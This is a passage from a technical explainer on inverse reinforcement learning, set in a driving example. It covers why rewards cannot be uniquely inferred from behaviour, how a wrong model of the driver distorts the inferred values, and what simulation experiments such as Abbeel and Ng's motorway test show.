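Suppose the expert is closing in on the van and can either brake or hold her speed. Braking has a reward of −0.5 and leads to a safe gap. Holding speed has a reward of 0 but leads to a near gap, which has a reward of −1 at the next step. There are no later rewards, and $\gamma=0.9$. Let $h$ be −1 at the near gap and 0 everywhere else. The reward for holding speed becomes $0.9\times(-1)=-0.9$, and the near gap's reward becomes $-1-(-1)=0$.

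On a wet road, braking fails half the time and leaves her in the near gap anyway.

| | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Holding speed | 0 | −0.9 |
| Being in the near gap | −1 | 0 |
| Total if she brakes, dry road | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Total if she holds speed, dry road | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Total if she brakes, wet road | −0.95 | −0.50 |
| Total if she holds speed, wet road | −0.90 | −0.90 |

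On the dry road, both reward functions favour braking by 0.4 points, and a softmax driver would brake 60% of the time under either. On the wet road, the true reward slightly favours holding speed, because braking carries a 0.5-point penalty and works only half the time. The shaped reward still favours braking by 0.4 points. It describes a driver who doesn't mind being close to the van but dislikes keeping her speed constant, so less effective brakes don't change her preference.

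Choosing the wrong action here loses only 0.05 points, but $h$ can be arbitrarily large. With $h=-11$ at the near gap, being too close earns 10 points and holding speed loses 9.9. The totals on the dry road are still −0.5 and −0.9. On the wet road, braking is now worth $-0.5+0.9\times0.5\times10=4$ points. A car that maximised this reward would brake there because the brakes might fail.

This is consistent with Ng, Harada and Russell's proof that shaping preserves the best policy in every environment, because their extra term depends on the state the car actually reaches. With their term, the car would lose the 0.9 points whenever it reached the near gap, however it got there, and braking on the wet road would score $-0.5-0.45=-0.95$, as it should. The function $r_h(s,a)$ instead averages over what happened on the dry road and assigns that average to the action. In the dry-road recordings,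 the driver reaches the near gap only by holding her speed, so an analyst can't tell from them whether she dislikes holding her speed or being in the near gap.

### Settling the reward by assumption

Economists often assume that they know the reward of one *anchor action* in every state. This supplies the $n$ missing facts. If $a_s$ is the anchor action in state $s$, the softmax formula gives

$$V(s)=r(s,a_s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a_s]-\log\pi(a_s\mid s).$$

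This is a set of $n$ linear equations for the $n$ values, with exactly one solution. The probabilities then give every other $Q$, and subtracting the discounted future value from each $Q$ gives the rewards.

The natural anchor for a driver would be to assume that holding speed has a reward of 0 in every state. That includes the near gap, so on the dry road the near gap carries no penalty and the total for holding speed is 0. Since braking is 0.4 points better, the analyst must conclude that the driver gets 0.4 points of enjoyment from braking. This reward function still fits the driving perfectly but still predicts the wet road wrongly. Rawat and Rust call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous" for this reason.

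Some settings offer a credible anchor. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues (2026) of people who read fiction in instalments. A reader can stop at any time, and it is reasonable to give stopping a reward of zero, but a driver in the middle lane of a motorway has no comparable option.

An analyst can also restrict the form of the reward, for example by letting it depend only on the state. With a state-only reward, the driver's choice between actions depends only on the values of the states they lead to. Two states are linked if different actions can lead to them from the same earlier state. Cao and colleagues prove that, when actions have deterministic outcomes, the recordings determine a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if chains of these links connect all the states. *Adversarial IRL* relies on a similar result. It trains one network for the reward and another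 for the shaping potential, and Rawat and Rust note that its guarantee requires deterministic outcomes and a state-only reward.

Braking has its own penalty in the example, so a state-only reward gives the wrong penalty for the near gap. The whole 0.4-point preference for braking would have to come from the near gap, making its penalty $0.4/0.9=0.44$ points instead of 1. This wrong value fits perfectly because the example has only one equation. With more states and actions, the equations usually outnumber the unknowns and may have no solution, which would reveal the mistake.

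Requiring the reward to be a weighted sum of features, as in the previous section, is a milder restriction, but it can still leave only one equation for two weights, as happened with the 4-second encounters.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example where knowing the features makes it possible to determine the reward. They simulated a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity drifts by itself. Observing the firm under two sizes of productivity shock did not determine the reward for every state and action. Once they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment), the same observations determined all three weights exactly. Those quantities can be taken from a firm's books, but nobody has a comparable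 list of what a driver cares about.

### Settling the reward by changing the conditions

The obvious remedy is to record the expert on the wet road too. Let $c$ be the extra cost of braking compared with holding speed, and $d$ the extra cost of the near gap compared with the safe one. She brakes 60% of the time on the dry road and 49% on the wet road. The exact log-odds are 0.4 and −0.05, so

$$0.9d-c=0.4,\qquad 0.45d-c=-0.05.$$

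Subtracting gives $d=1$ and $c=0.5$, the true values. This works without an anchor action because the wet road changes what braking leads to but not how braking feels.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose that experts with the same reward function act in two environments that have the same states and actions but different transition probabilities or discount factors. Their policies determine the reward up to a constant if the environments differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of potentials. Identification fails if a potential $h_1$ in one environment and another potential $h_2$ in the other lead to the same shaped reward, that is, if

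$$\gamma_1\mathbb{E}_1[h_1(s')\mid s,a]-h_1(s)=\gamma_2\mathbb{E}_2[h_2(s')\mid s,a]-h_2(s)$$

for every state and action, except in the trivial case where the potentials are constant. An analyst who saw only the two policies could never rule such a reward out.

Rolland and colleagues turn this condition into a test that a computer can run before anyone collects driving data. The test puts the transition probabilities and discount factors of both environments into one matrix, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank $2n-1$, where $n$ is the number of states. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states, the rank was always 35, so the reward was identifiable every time. This result may not carry over to two roads on the same commute, because random environments differ in nearly every respect and the roads may hardly differ at all.

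The amount of driving the analyst needs depends on how much the two roads differ. To estimate $d$ with a standard error of 0.1 points, she would need about 4,000 encounters on each road if braking fails half the time on the wet one. If it failed once in a hundred times, the log-odds would be 0.400 and 0.391, and she would need about ten million. Cao and colleagues point out more generally that when the equations are nearly redundant, errors in the estimated policies and transition probabilities can cause large errors in the answer.

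The method also assumes that the driver wants the same things in both environments. Suppose the near gap bothers her more in the rain, so that its penalty there is 1.5 points instead of 1. The log-odds on the wet road would then be $0.45\times1.5-0.5=0.175$. An analyst who assumed a single reward function would get $d=0.5$ and $c=0.05$. His value for $d$ would be half the true penalty for closeness on a dry road and a third of the true penalty on a wet one. If he allowed a separate penalty for each kind of road, he would again have more unknowns than equations.

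Instead of comparing driving on different roads, an analyst can compare two drivers on the same road who have the same reward function but plan different distances ahead. Differences in their choices can help separate immediate rewards from later ones. The analyst has to know both drivers' discount factors and assume that the drivers differ in nothing else.

A known end to the trip can also help. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) studied this case in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for actions whose outcomes are certain, and Cao and colleagues extended it to uncertain outcomes. Suppose the reward function stays the same throughout and the analyst knows the value of every final state. At the last step, the driver's choices reflect only her immediate reward and that known value. One step earlier, they also reflect the rewards of the step still to come. Comparing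 her choices at different distances from the end separates the immediate reward from the value of what follows, provided she could have reached every state in the same number of steps from the start and her possible routes vary enough in how long she spends in each state. On a real trip, she continues to a destination after the last exit, and an analyst rarely knows how much she values arriving there.

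Some ambiguity remains no matter how many experts are observed. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never identifiable, even up to a constant, if the state includes a variable, such as the weather, that changes independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state. If every action earned 5 extra points whenever it rained, the driver would do nothing differently, because she can't control the rain. This ambiguity would be harmless in a car already on the road, but not in a system that used the inferred reward to decide whether to set out in the rain.

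### Predictions that don't need a unique reward

An analyst may only want to predict how the expert would drive under new conditions. Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021), whom Rawat and Rust quote, find that such predictions can depend on the assumptions used to pick a reward, but that there are "important classes of counterfactuals that are robust". The shaping formula shows whether predictions depend on these assumptions in some simple cases.

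Suppose a new penalty takes 0.2 points from the driver whenever she holds her speed on the dry road. Adding it to both the true reward and the shaped one leaves the difference between them unchanged, so both still predict the same behaviour, with the driver now braking 65% of the time. She also loses the same number of points because of the penalty under both. Predictions also stay the same under both rewards if an action such as overtaking is banned, because the remaining actions still lead to the same states as before. To predict the effect of a fine in euros, though, the analyst would have to know how many points a euro is worth to her, which a driving log can't show because it contains no prices.

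Predictions can fail when the consequences of actions change, as on the wet road, or when the driver becomes more or less patient. Rolland and colleagues give an exact test for these cases too. Every reward function that fits the old environments produces the right policy in the new one if and only if watching an expert in the new environment would reveal nothing more about the reward.

They illustrate this with a simulated grid of 400 states where wind pushes the agent around. The agent's actions don't affect the wind, so the reward is not identifiable. After they observed four experts under different wind patterns, further experts added no information, and a policy trained on the recovered reward was optimal under a new pattern. The recovered reward was wrong, but only in ways that didn't affect steering in wind. For driving, this suggests recording the expert under many road conditions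 and then running the test on the conditions a car is likely to meet. The test requires the transition probabilities for those conditions, which the engineer may not have.

### Picking one reward from those that fit

Without further information, an engineer still has to choose a reward function for the car. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, review how existing methods choose. Many use any reward that fits, without knowing whether it is the right one. A more cautious method finds the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall across all the rewards that fit. This requires an arbitrary limit on the size of the rewards, since otherwise the worst shortfall is infinite. Lazzati and Metelli prefer to minimise the average shortfall, which requires a prior over the rewards.

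The usual prior treats all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely. This can provably make some policies more probable than others before anyone has seen the expert drive. A prior proposed to avoid this problem limits the values of states and the advantages of actions instead of the rewards. With the right limits, every policy in the original environment gets equal weight. The policy with the smallest average shortfall is then best for the *reward centroid*, the average of all the reward functions that fit.

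For a softmax driver, the centroid is $\log\pi(a\mid s)$, up to a change of scale. For a perfectly optimal driver, it is 1 for the action she took in each state she visited and 0 for the alternatives. Planning with the centroid in the original environment, meaning on roads like the recorded ones, is guaranteed to give a policy that is also optimal for her true reward.

On the wet road, the centroid gives −0.51 for braking, −0.91 for holding speed and 0 for being in the near gap, so the car brakes. Lazzati and Metelli's simulations show the same tendency. In one, an expert moves right across a grid and stops. The new grid reverses the directions, so the action "right" moves the agent left. A planner with the centroid reward still largely repeats the expert's actions in the states she visited.

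Averaging without favouring any policy therefore gives roughly the same result as behavioural cloning. Any advantage IRL has on unfamiliar roads must come from something the engineer adds to the recordings, such as a list of features, an anchor action or a second set of road conditions, and is only as reliable as that addition.

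## Theory: how a wrong model of the driver distorts the inferred values

The ambiguity described so far remains even when the model of the driver is exactly right. But any model is wrong to some degree, because real drivers misjudge distances, act on reflex and notice things that no log contains. As a result, the weights that best predict a driver's actions may differ from her real trade-offs, even when only one set of weights fits the recordings best.

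Steinhardt illustrates this with a straight line fitted to data from a curve. Braking distance plotted against speed is one such curve. If a car slows by 5 metres per second every second, its braking distance in metres is the square of its speed divided by 10. A straight line fitted to speeds between 0 and 10 metres per second rises by 1 metre for each extra metre per second, while a line fitted to speeds between 20 and 30 rises by 5. Each line stays within 2 metres of the true distance over its own range, but the low-speed line predicts 28 metres at 30 metres per second, where the true distance is 90. More measurements at low speeds would not help, because they would give the same line.

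The slope of such a line has no true value, since the relationship isn't a straight line. But a driver's trade-off between risk and delay may well have a true value, which makes it easy to mistake the fitted weights for her preferences. Steinhardt calls this "a notational sleight of hand".

### Roads with better sightlines

In the earlier overtaking example, the driver stayed behind 80% of the time when the delay was 4 seconds and 50% of the time when it was 10. Her weights were 0.231 for time and 2.31 for risk, so one unit of risk mattered as much to her as 10 seconds of delay. Suppose she can see further ahead on the roads where the delay is 10 seconds, so overtaking there carries only half a unit of risk. She takes this into account, but the model still assigns one unit of risk to every overtake.

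Her log-odds of staying on the 10-second roads are now $2.31\times0.5-0.231\times10=-1.155$, which means that she stays 24% of the time. The analyst therefore solves

$$w_{\text{risk}}-4\,w_{\text{time}}=1.386,\qquad w_{\text{risk}}-10\,w_{\text{time}}=-1.155,$$

and gets $w_{\text{time}}=0.42$ and $w_{\text{risk}}=3.08$. He concludes that the risk is worth 7.3 seconds to her. His model reproduces both percentages exactly, so no test on these roads will reveal the mistake. On a 10-second road with poor sightlines, however, it predicts that she will stay 24% of the time, and she would actually stay 50%. A car that planned with these weights would overtake on such a road to save 8 seconds, which by the driver's own standards isn't worth the risk.

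The result also depends on which roads happen to be in the log:

| Share of 10-second encounters with good sightlines | How often she stays at 10 seconds | Inferred worth of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10 s |
| Half | 37% | 8.3 s |
| All | 24% | 7.3 s |

The driver is the same in every row, and the model always matches how often she stays at each delay. More data would shrink the standard errors, but the estimate would still depend on the mix of roads.

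Recording a third delay might expose the problem. At 16 seconds with good sightlines, the model predicts that she will stay 2% of the time, but she would actually stay 7% of the time. But if the risk falls steadily as the delay grows, reaching zero at 16 seconds, the wrong weights fit her choices at every delay in between. A third delay is a useful test only if the missing factor doesn't change in step with a factor already in the model.

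One could call the model well-specified on these roads under Steinhardt's definition, because some weights match the driver's actions there. It is still wrong about the process that produced those actions, because it treats the risk as the same on every road when the risk varies, and no weights can correct this.

His own example is a shopper who prefers cold drinks on warm days, in data that don't include the temperature. A model might attribute the preference to some other variable that happens to go with warm weather, as the overtaking model attributed the effect of good sightlines to impatience. The estimate of what the shopper wants might also become less certain, or the model might rate the drinks as closer in value than they are, so that chance can explain the switching. A similar error would occur with a driver who overtakes whenever she can see far enough and never otherwise. If the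 view is clear half the time at both delays, the fitted weights on risk and time are both zero, as if she cared about neither, even though she follows a firm rule.

These errors differ from overfitting, in which an analyst with too little data for a complex model fits the noise. Held-out trips on the same roads would reveal overfitting, and a longer log would reduce it. The errors also differ from non-identifiability, in which the true reward function is one of many that fit equally well. In the sightline example, the only pair of weights that fits is wrong.

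### Actions, information and long-term plans

Steinhardt and Evans describe several things an analyst can misunderstand about a person, starting with the actions available to her. If he thinks she could have done something that she couldn't, he may conclude that she strongly prefers not to do it.

Suppose the original driver, on roads with ordinary sightlines, tows a heavy trailer on half her trips and can't overtake on those. Over all trips, she stays behind 90% of the time when the delay is 4 seconds and 75% of the time when it is 10. An analyst who doesn't know about the trailer will again fit both percentages exactly, but will calculate that she treats the risk as equivalent to 16 seconds of delay instead of 10.

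It may also be unclear what counts as an action. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a pilot who hits back by reflex when someone attacks him, and ask whether this is informative about his values. The same question applies to a driver who swerves around a plastic bag before she has recognised it. The steering log records the swerve like any other input, so an algorithm that treats every input as a choice assumes that the swerve reflects her values. The algorithm can't test this assumption against the log, because the log doesn't record her mental processes.

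In the sightline example, the driver knew more than the model allowed for, but a driver can also know less. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*. Their simulated driver crosses a small grid with parked cars, traffic cones and patches of ice. The driver gains 100 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for hitting a cone and loses 100 for hitting a parked car. The ice has no penalty of its own, but the car slips sideways on it 40% of the time. The driver plans as if some of the ice weren't there, and therefore drives over it.

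Standard IRL assumes that she saw the ice, so the obvious explanation is that she likes it. The researchers gave the IRL procedure her true rewards for everything else and let it fit a bonus for driving on ice, another for ice between cones, two kinds of random error and the discount factor. The fit was still poor. The original driver used two patches of ice between the cones about equally, but the fitted driver largely avoided one of them and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

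In this case, predictive fit did reveal that the model was wrong. The researchers had picked the scenario to show that this can happen. The reward function also had little freedom, which helped. If free to take any value for every state and action, it could have matched how often the driver took each action in each state, as the log-policy reward always can. A more flexible reward function would therefore have hidden much of the evidence against the model.

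A driver's knowledge also changes with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for modelling people's mistakes assume that a person's policy stays fixed. This assumption does not fit the learners in Yaak's recordings well. A learner who overtakes more each month may be discovering that overtaking is safer than she thought, but a model with a fixed policy would average over the months and might treat the change as noise.

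An analyst can also misread a long-term plan. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. The assumption that this person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the actions correctly. Similarly, suppose a driver pulls in behind a slow lorry early so as not to miss her exit, follows it for 99 seconds and then leaves the motorway. The assumption that she enjoys following lorries is right for 99 of the 100 seconds.

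A model with the driver's exact plan would predict every action correctly, but a model with the right goal and small errors in timing can predict worse than one with the wrong goal. Suppose that she follows the lorry in 99% of the seconds observed, and that the lorry-lover model always assigns a probability of 0.99 to following it. Its average log-probability is $0.99\ln0.99+0.01\ln0.01\approx-0.056$. A model that has the right goal but predicts her timing less precisely, and so assigns each of her actions a probability of 0.94, scores $\ln0.94\approx-0.062$. An analyst who chose the model with the better predictive fit would choose the wrong values. The mistake would matter if a new slip road let her leave earlier, because the lorry-lover model predicts that she would stay behind the lorry.

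Steinhardt and Evans think it is reasonable to expect a model with the right goal to predict many details correctly too, such as when the driver checks her mirror or starts to indicate, but they do not find this reassuring. Researchers expected language models based on grammatical trees to predict text better than models that treat it as little more than a string of words, but the simpler models did better. The trees mattered mainly in rare sentences, just as the driver's goal matters mainly at the exit. Steinhardt and Evans suggest identifying the predictions most closely tied to the reward function and concentrating on getting those right, though this requires some idea of the goal in advance.

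Short recordings make the problem worse. In a dataset of brief clips of many drivers, an analyst may not be able to tell whether two people behind lorries want different things or are at different stages of the same plan. Following the same drivers over whole trips would help separate these explanations. But with longer plans, the analyst also has more chances to make the small errors that remove the right model's advantage.

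### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Moving beyond examples of particular errors, Skalse and Abate (2023) ask in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* which errors are harmless whatever the true reward function is. They assume unlimited data and compare the inferred reward with the true one by two standards. The weaker standard requires both to have the same best policies, and the stronger requires both to rank all policies in the same order.

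They examine perfect optimality, maximum causal entropy and the Boltzmann-rational model, which is the softmax rule that Bayesian IRL usually uses.

| Assumed model | When the best policies are still right | When the whole ranking is still right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | Never | Never |
| Boltzmann-rational | If the expert takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | If only the noise level is wrong |
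| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition | If only the noise level is wrong |

For example, suppose an expert takes the better of two actions 70% of the time, whether it is slightly better or far better. The Boltzmann-rational model is wrong about her because it predicts fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The inferred reward would still favour the right action in every state, but it would give a near-tie and an emergency equal importance. The guarantee also covers only the environment in which the analyst recorded her. In the sightline example, the wrong weights favoured staying at 4 seconds and overtaking at 10, both correct on the recorded roads. The error affected the car's choice only on a road with a different combination of delay and visibility.

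A wrong noise level is harmless because it only rescales the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this fact in a more optimistic result. If a single reward function close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour in every environment, the learned reward transfers to new environments about as well as the expert does. This result covers a driver who is slightly mistaken about her task in the same way everywhere, but not the sightline example, where the weights that explain her choices on one set of roads don't explain them on another.

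None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. This is a serious restriction because engineers usually choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and studies disagree widely about how people discount the future. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, although they had presumed in 2023 that it would.

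One measure of the distance between two reward functions runs from 0, when both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs are close to 0.5 apart. If the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, the inferred reward function can be at least about 0.5 away from the true one, so it may be no better a guide than one picked at random.

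Their explanation uses potential shaping. Suppose a driver can go straight home or stop at a service station on the way. From any reward function, we can make a second one by adding $0.9x$ points for pulling in and subtracting $x$ points for leaving at the next step. An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 can't tell the two apart, because the gain cancels the discounted loss, so the analyst's method might return either function. But if the driver's discount factor is really 0.89, the second function makes the stop worth $0.9x-0.89x=0.01x$ points more. With $x=1{,}000$, this is 10 points, which could outweigh everything else she wants.

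The example for transition probabilities is a grid where moves are either exact or slippery. On the slippery grid, an agent that tries to go right moves straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. One reward function could give 1 point for each of these moves, and another could give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Trying to go right on the slippery grid earns an average of 1 point under both, so they lead to the same behaviour there. On the exact grid, the first function rewards going right and the second penalises it.

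Even with the right discount factor and transition probabilities, small errors in the estimated policy can reverse the inferred preferences. A driver who stays 50.1% of the time and one who stays 49.9% of the time have opposite preferences, but telling them apart would take hundreds of thousands of encounters. Excluding reward functions with small values doesn't solve this, because a function can have large values that mostly cancel, leaving a tiny preference.

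Skalse and Abate describe their analysis as a worst-case one, in which a single pair of reward functions is enough to rule out a guarantee. Few people would propose that a driver gains 900 points by entering a service station and loses 1,000 by leaving it. The overtaking model has only two weights, so it can't represent such rewards. In that model, if the true risk on the 10-second roads were 0.99 units instead of 1, the analyst would infer that a unit of risk is worth 9.9 seconds instead of 10, so a 1% error in the risk would cause a 1% error in the inferred value. Skalse and Abate therefore suggest restricting the possible reward functions, but this helps only if the driver's true reward function satisfies the restriction.

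### Separating what a driver wants from what she gets wrong

A more realistic model would let the driver make systematic mistakes, and the analyst could try to infer those mistakes together with the driver's values, though inferring both at once is much harder than inferring either alone. In the study of ignored ice, Banerjee and colleagues recovered some of their simulated drivers' attentional biases quite accurately, but they assumed the reward function was known. IRL does the reverse, inferring the reward function while assuming the biases are known.

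Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the rule that turns a person's reward function into her behaviour a *planner*. It includes all her skill, biases and errors. They assume that the analyst knows exactly what she would do in every state. Even then, any reward function can explain her behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner, so an analyst who knows nothing about the planner can learn nothing about the reward function from her driving.

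This matters for anyone who wants to act on the driver's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards to show that, whatever policy a car follows, its shortfall under some possible reward function is at least half the worst shortfall of any policy under any reward function.

The usual response to too many explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Three absurd explanations turn out to be very simple:

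- The driver wants nothing. Her reward is zero everywhere, and her planner produces the recorded driving whatever the reward is.
- She wants to do exactly what she does. Each action she takes earns 1 point, every alternative earns 0, and her planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She hates everything she does. Each action she takes loses 1 point, every alternative earns 0, and her planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

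The proof is short. Take any explanation that fits, including the true one. Applying its planner to its reward function gives the driver's policy $\pi$, and a few more instructions turn $\pi$ into any of these three explanations. If $K$ is the length of the shortest program, then for the driver who wants nothing

$$K(\text{fixed planner},\,0)\le K(\text{true planner},\,\text{true reward})+c,$$

where $c$ is the length of the extra instructions. The same bound holds for the other two. It depends on a programming language in which these instructions are short, as they are in ordinary languages.

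Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also adds very little to a program. The explanation that a driver is skilled and wants to avoid collisions is therefore about as simple as the explanation that she wants collisions and is systematically terrible at causing them. Both predict the same driving on every road, so we can't tell them apart by recording her on more kinds of road. This differs from the ambiguity in the previous section, which enough variety in the conditions could sometimes remove.

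They prove that the absurd explanations are among the simplest, but only conjecture that a sensible explanation would be more complex. They argue for this because people's biases are detailed and irregular, cultures and individuals disagree about what is rational, and nobody has found a simple way to derive a person's values from her behaviour. If the conjecture is right, preferring simple explanations would favour the absurd ones.

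Engineers would reject a model in which a driving instructor is trying to crash, but the result also applies to ordinary questions about her driving. The original driver's choices between staying and overtaking could mean that she judges the risk correctly and gives it a weight of 2.31, or that she always underestimates the risk by half and gives it a weight of 4.62. Both explanations predict the same choices on every road. But an automated car that judges risk correctly should overtake to save more than 10 seconds under the first explanation, and only to save more than 20 under the second.

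To choose between them, the analyst has to assume something about how well she judges risk. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, because they concern what counts as approximately rational behaviour. They note that people constantly attribute wants and mistakes to one another, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, they conclude that people must share assumptions not learned from observation alone. They hope that a few such assumptions would be enough to infer the rest from data.

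### Prediction across many situations

As a remedy, Steinhardt proposes accepting an inferred reward function only if it predicts the person's actions well in many different situations, including ones that could occur but haven't. Any part of the reward function that would affect the person's actions in at least one of those situations then has to be right.

This would solve several of the problems above. Including 10-second roads with poor sightlines would show that the overtaking model is wrong, because it predicts that the driver stays 24% of the time and the driver actually stays 50% of the time. Opening an earlier slip road would show that the other driver doesn't enjoy following lorries. But, as Steinhardt acknowledges, nobody has data from situations that didn't occur. One commenter on his post also doubted that the proposal avoids misspecification, since predicting what would happen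 in other situations requires a model, which may also be wrong.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which beliefs about the world are consistent with an agent's behaviour, and which actions the agent might therefore take when conditions change. An analyst could be similarly cautious about an untested road by reporting a range of possible behaviour instead of a single prediction.

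Even a model that predicts behaviour perfectly in every situation may infer the wrong values. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available. He may be in denial about the health effects, or convinced that he would relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour in a wide range of situations. An assistant that acted on this theory might offer him cigarettes, and most people would think it had misunderstood what Bob wants.

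A driver who checks her phone at every red light, and wishes she didn't, presents the same problem. She may do it in any car or city, so a reward function that includes a liking for checking her phone would predict her behavior in all of them. We would hesitate to call this liking one of her values because of what we know about habits. Steinhardt and Evans think this kind of insight is hard to express as a formal assumption, or even as a requirement to predict well in new situations.

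Another commenter on Steinhardt's post was more optimistic, arguing that a system capable of doing science would not keep fitting a straight line to an obvious curve, but would try other models until one fitted. This is a good answer where the errors show up in the data. Such a system might detect from the camera footage that the driver overtakes more often when the road ahead is clear, and add sightlines to its model. It would have less evidence for this change if the footage never showed what she could see. It also could not tell from her driving whether she underestimates the risk or is willing to accept it, because both explanations predict her actions perfectly.

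Paul Christiano addresses this reply in his essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines an analyst with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do in every possible situation. Even then, he argues, finding a reasonable account of what she wants is an unsolved problem, because the analyst needs a model of her mistakes and the table doesn't mark which actions were mistakes. Without such a model, an automated car could match its teacher's driving but would have no basis for improving on it.

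Another reply is that some choices are better evidence of a person's values than others. People may choose more in line with what they want when they have time to think, consult experts or try out the options first. Bob might decide to quit under those conditions. A driving instructor has only a moment to decide whether to brake, but she could watch the footage that evening and say which response she would have preferred. If she said she had misjudged the gap, that would be evidence that she was mistaken about the risk rather than careless about it.

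Treating the instructor's evening verdict as more authoritative than her braking is itself a normative assumption, though a plausible one. Reflective judgements can also be unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's answers about their own values changed with the order of the questions, and an experiment in which some participants changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. An analyst relying on this verdict would have to decide how long the instructor should reflect and whose arguments she should hear first.

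## Simulation experiments in which the true reward is known

An experimenter who simulates a driver can choose the driver's reward function, run IRL on the simulated driving, and compare the inferred reward function with the chosen one. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain in *Human irrationality* that nobody can run this check on real people, because inferring what people want from their behaviour or reports already requires assumptions about how they err.

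The weakness of simulations is that the experimenter also decides what mistakes, if any, the demonstrator makes. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, taught a simulated robot arm preferences that depend on the situation, such as keeping further from a stove when it is hot. Simulated users compared pairs of situations, and the researchers measured how often the learned reward ranked new pairs the same way as the true reward. Their method needed a tenth as many answers as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy. But the simulated users chose by the same softmax formula that the method assumes, so the result may not hold for people who choose differently. The researchers also tested the method with 12 people, whose true reward functions were unknown.

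### Five ways of driving on a simulated motorway

Abbeel and Ng tested their feature-matching algorithm on a simulated three-lane motorway. The car travels at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the others. It can steer into any of the three lanes or drive off the road on either side, and since it can't brake, it sometimes has to leave the road to avoid a collision. One of the two researchers demonstrated five styles:

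- **Nice:** avoid collisions above all, and prefer the right lane to the middle, the middle to the left, and any lane to driving off the road.
- **Nasty:** hit as many cars as possible.
- **Right lane nice:** stay in the right lane, but leave the road to avoid hitting cars.
- **Right lane nasty:** drive off the road on the right, but come back to hit cars in the right lane.
- **Middle lane:** stay in the middle lane and ignore all other cars, crashing into any that are in the way.

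Each two-minute demonstration gave 1,200 samples. Five of the 15 features described the car's position across the road, and the other ten described its distance from the closest car in its lane. After 30 rounds of the algorithm, the researchers inspected the resulting policies and picked one for each style. The table compares three of the demonstrations with the policies the researchers picked.

| Share of time | In collision | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off road, right |
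|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice, demonstrated | 0% | 13% | 20% | 60% | 7% |
| Nice, learned | 0.01% | 9% | 23% | 60% | 8% |
| Nasty, demonstrated | 12% | 6% | 47% | 47% | 0% |
| Nasty, learned | 13% | 10% | 32% | 58% | 0% |
| Right lane nasty, demonstrated | 6% | 0% | 0.3% | 29% | 71% |
| Right lane nasty, learned | 6% | 0% | 0% | 27% | 73% |

The learned policies reproduced all five styles, although the nasty one spent much less time in the middle lane than the demonstration did. But this experiment tests whether the method can imitate a style, not whether it can recover values, because the researcher followed a verbal description. As Abbeel and Ng point out, they had no true reward to score the results against.

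They report the weights behind each policy and find that most make intuitive sense. For the nice style, collisions and driving off the road have negative weights, and the right lane has the largest positive one. The nice driver was also supposed to prefer the middle lane to the left, but those two weights are nearly equal, at 0.0078 and 0.0077. In the middle-lane style, the driver never used the other lanes, so the demonstration contained no evidence about which was worse. The right lane still has almost twice the penalty of the left, −0.51 against −0.28. This difference comes from the policies the algorithm had tried in earlier rounds.

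In a separate experiment, Abbeel and Ng assigned random positive rewards to a few regions of a large grid. Their algorithm came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, while methods that copied the expert's actions needed far more. They scored the algorithm by the performance of the best policy in its collection, not by the accuracy of its reward weights. Identifying that policy requires knowing the true reward.

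### Leaving a task until the last day

Steinhardt and Evans used a simulation to show how IRL can wrongly infer indifference from procrastination. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. She loses 1 point for working and later earns a reward $R$, minus a tiny penalty for each day of delay. She waits until the ninth day to do the task.

A rational person would do the task on the first day or never, but a *hyperbolic discounter*, who divides the value of anything $t$ days away by $1+kt$, might behave as Alice does. Suppose that $k=1$, that $R=2.5$, and that the reward arrives a day after the work. Working today is then worth $-1+2.5/2=0.25$ points to Alice, and working tomorrow is worth $-1/2+2.5/3=0.33$. She decides to work tomorrow, and makes the same decision every day until the last. On that day her only alternative is never doing the task, which is worth 0, so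 she does it.

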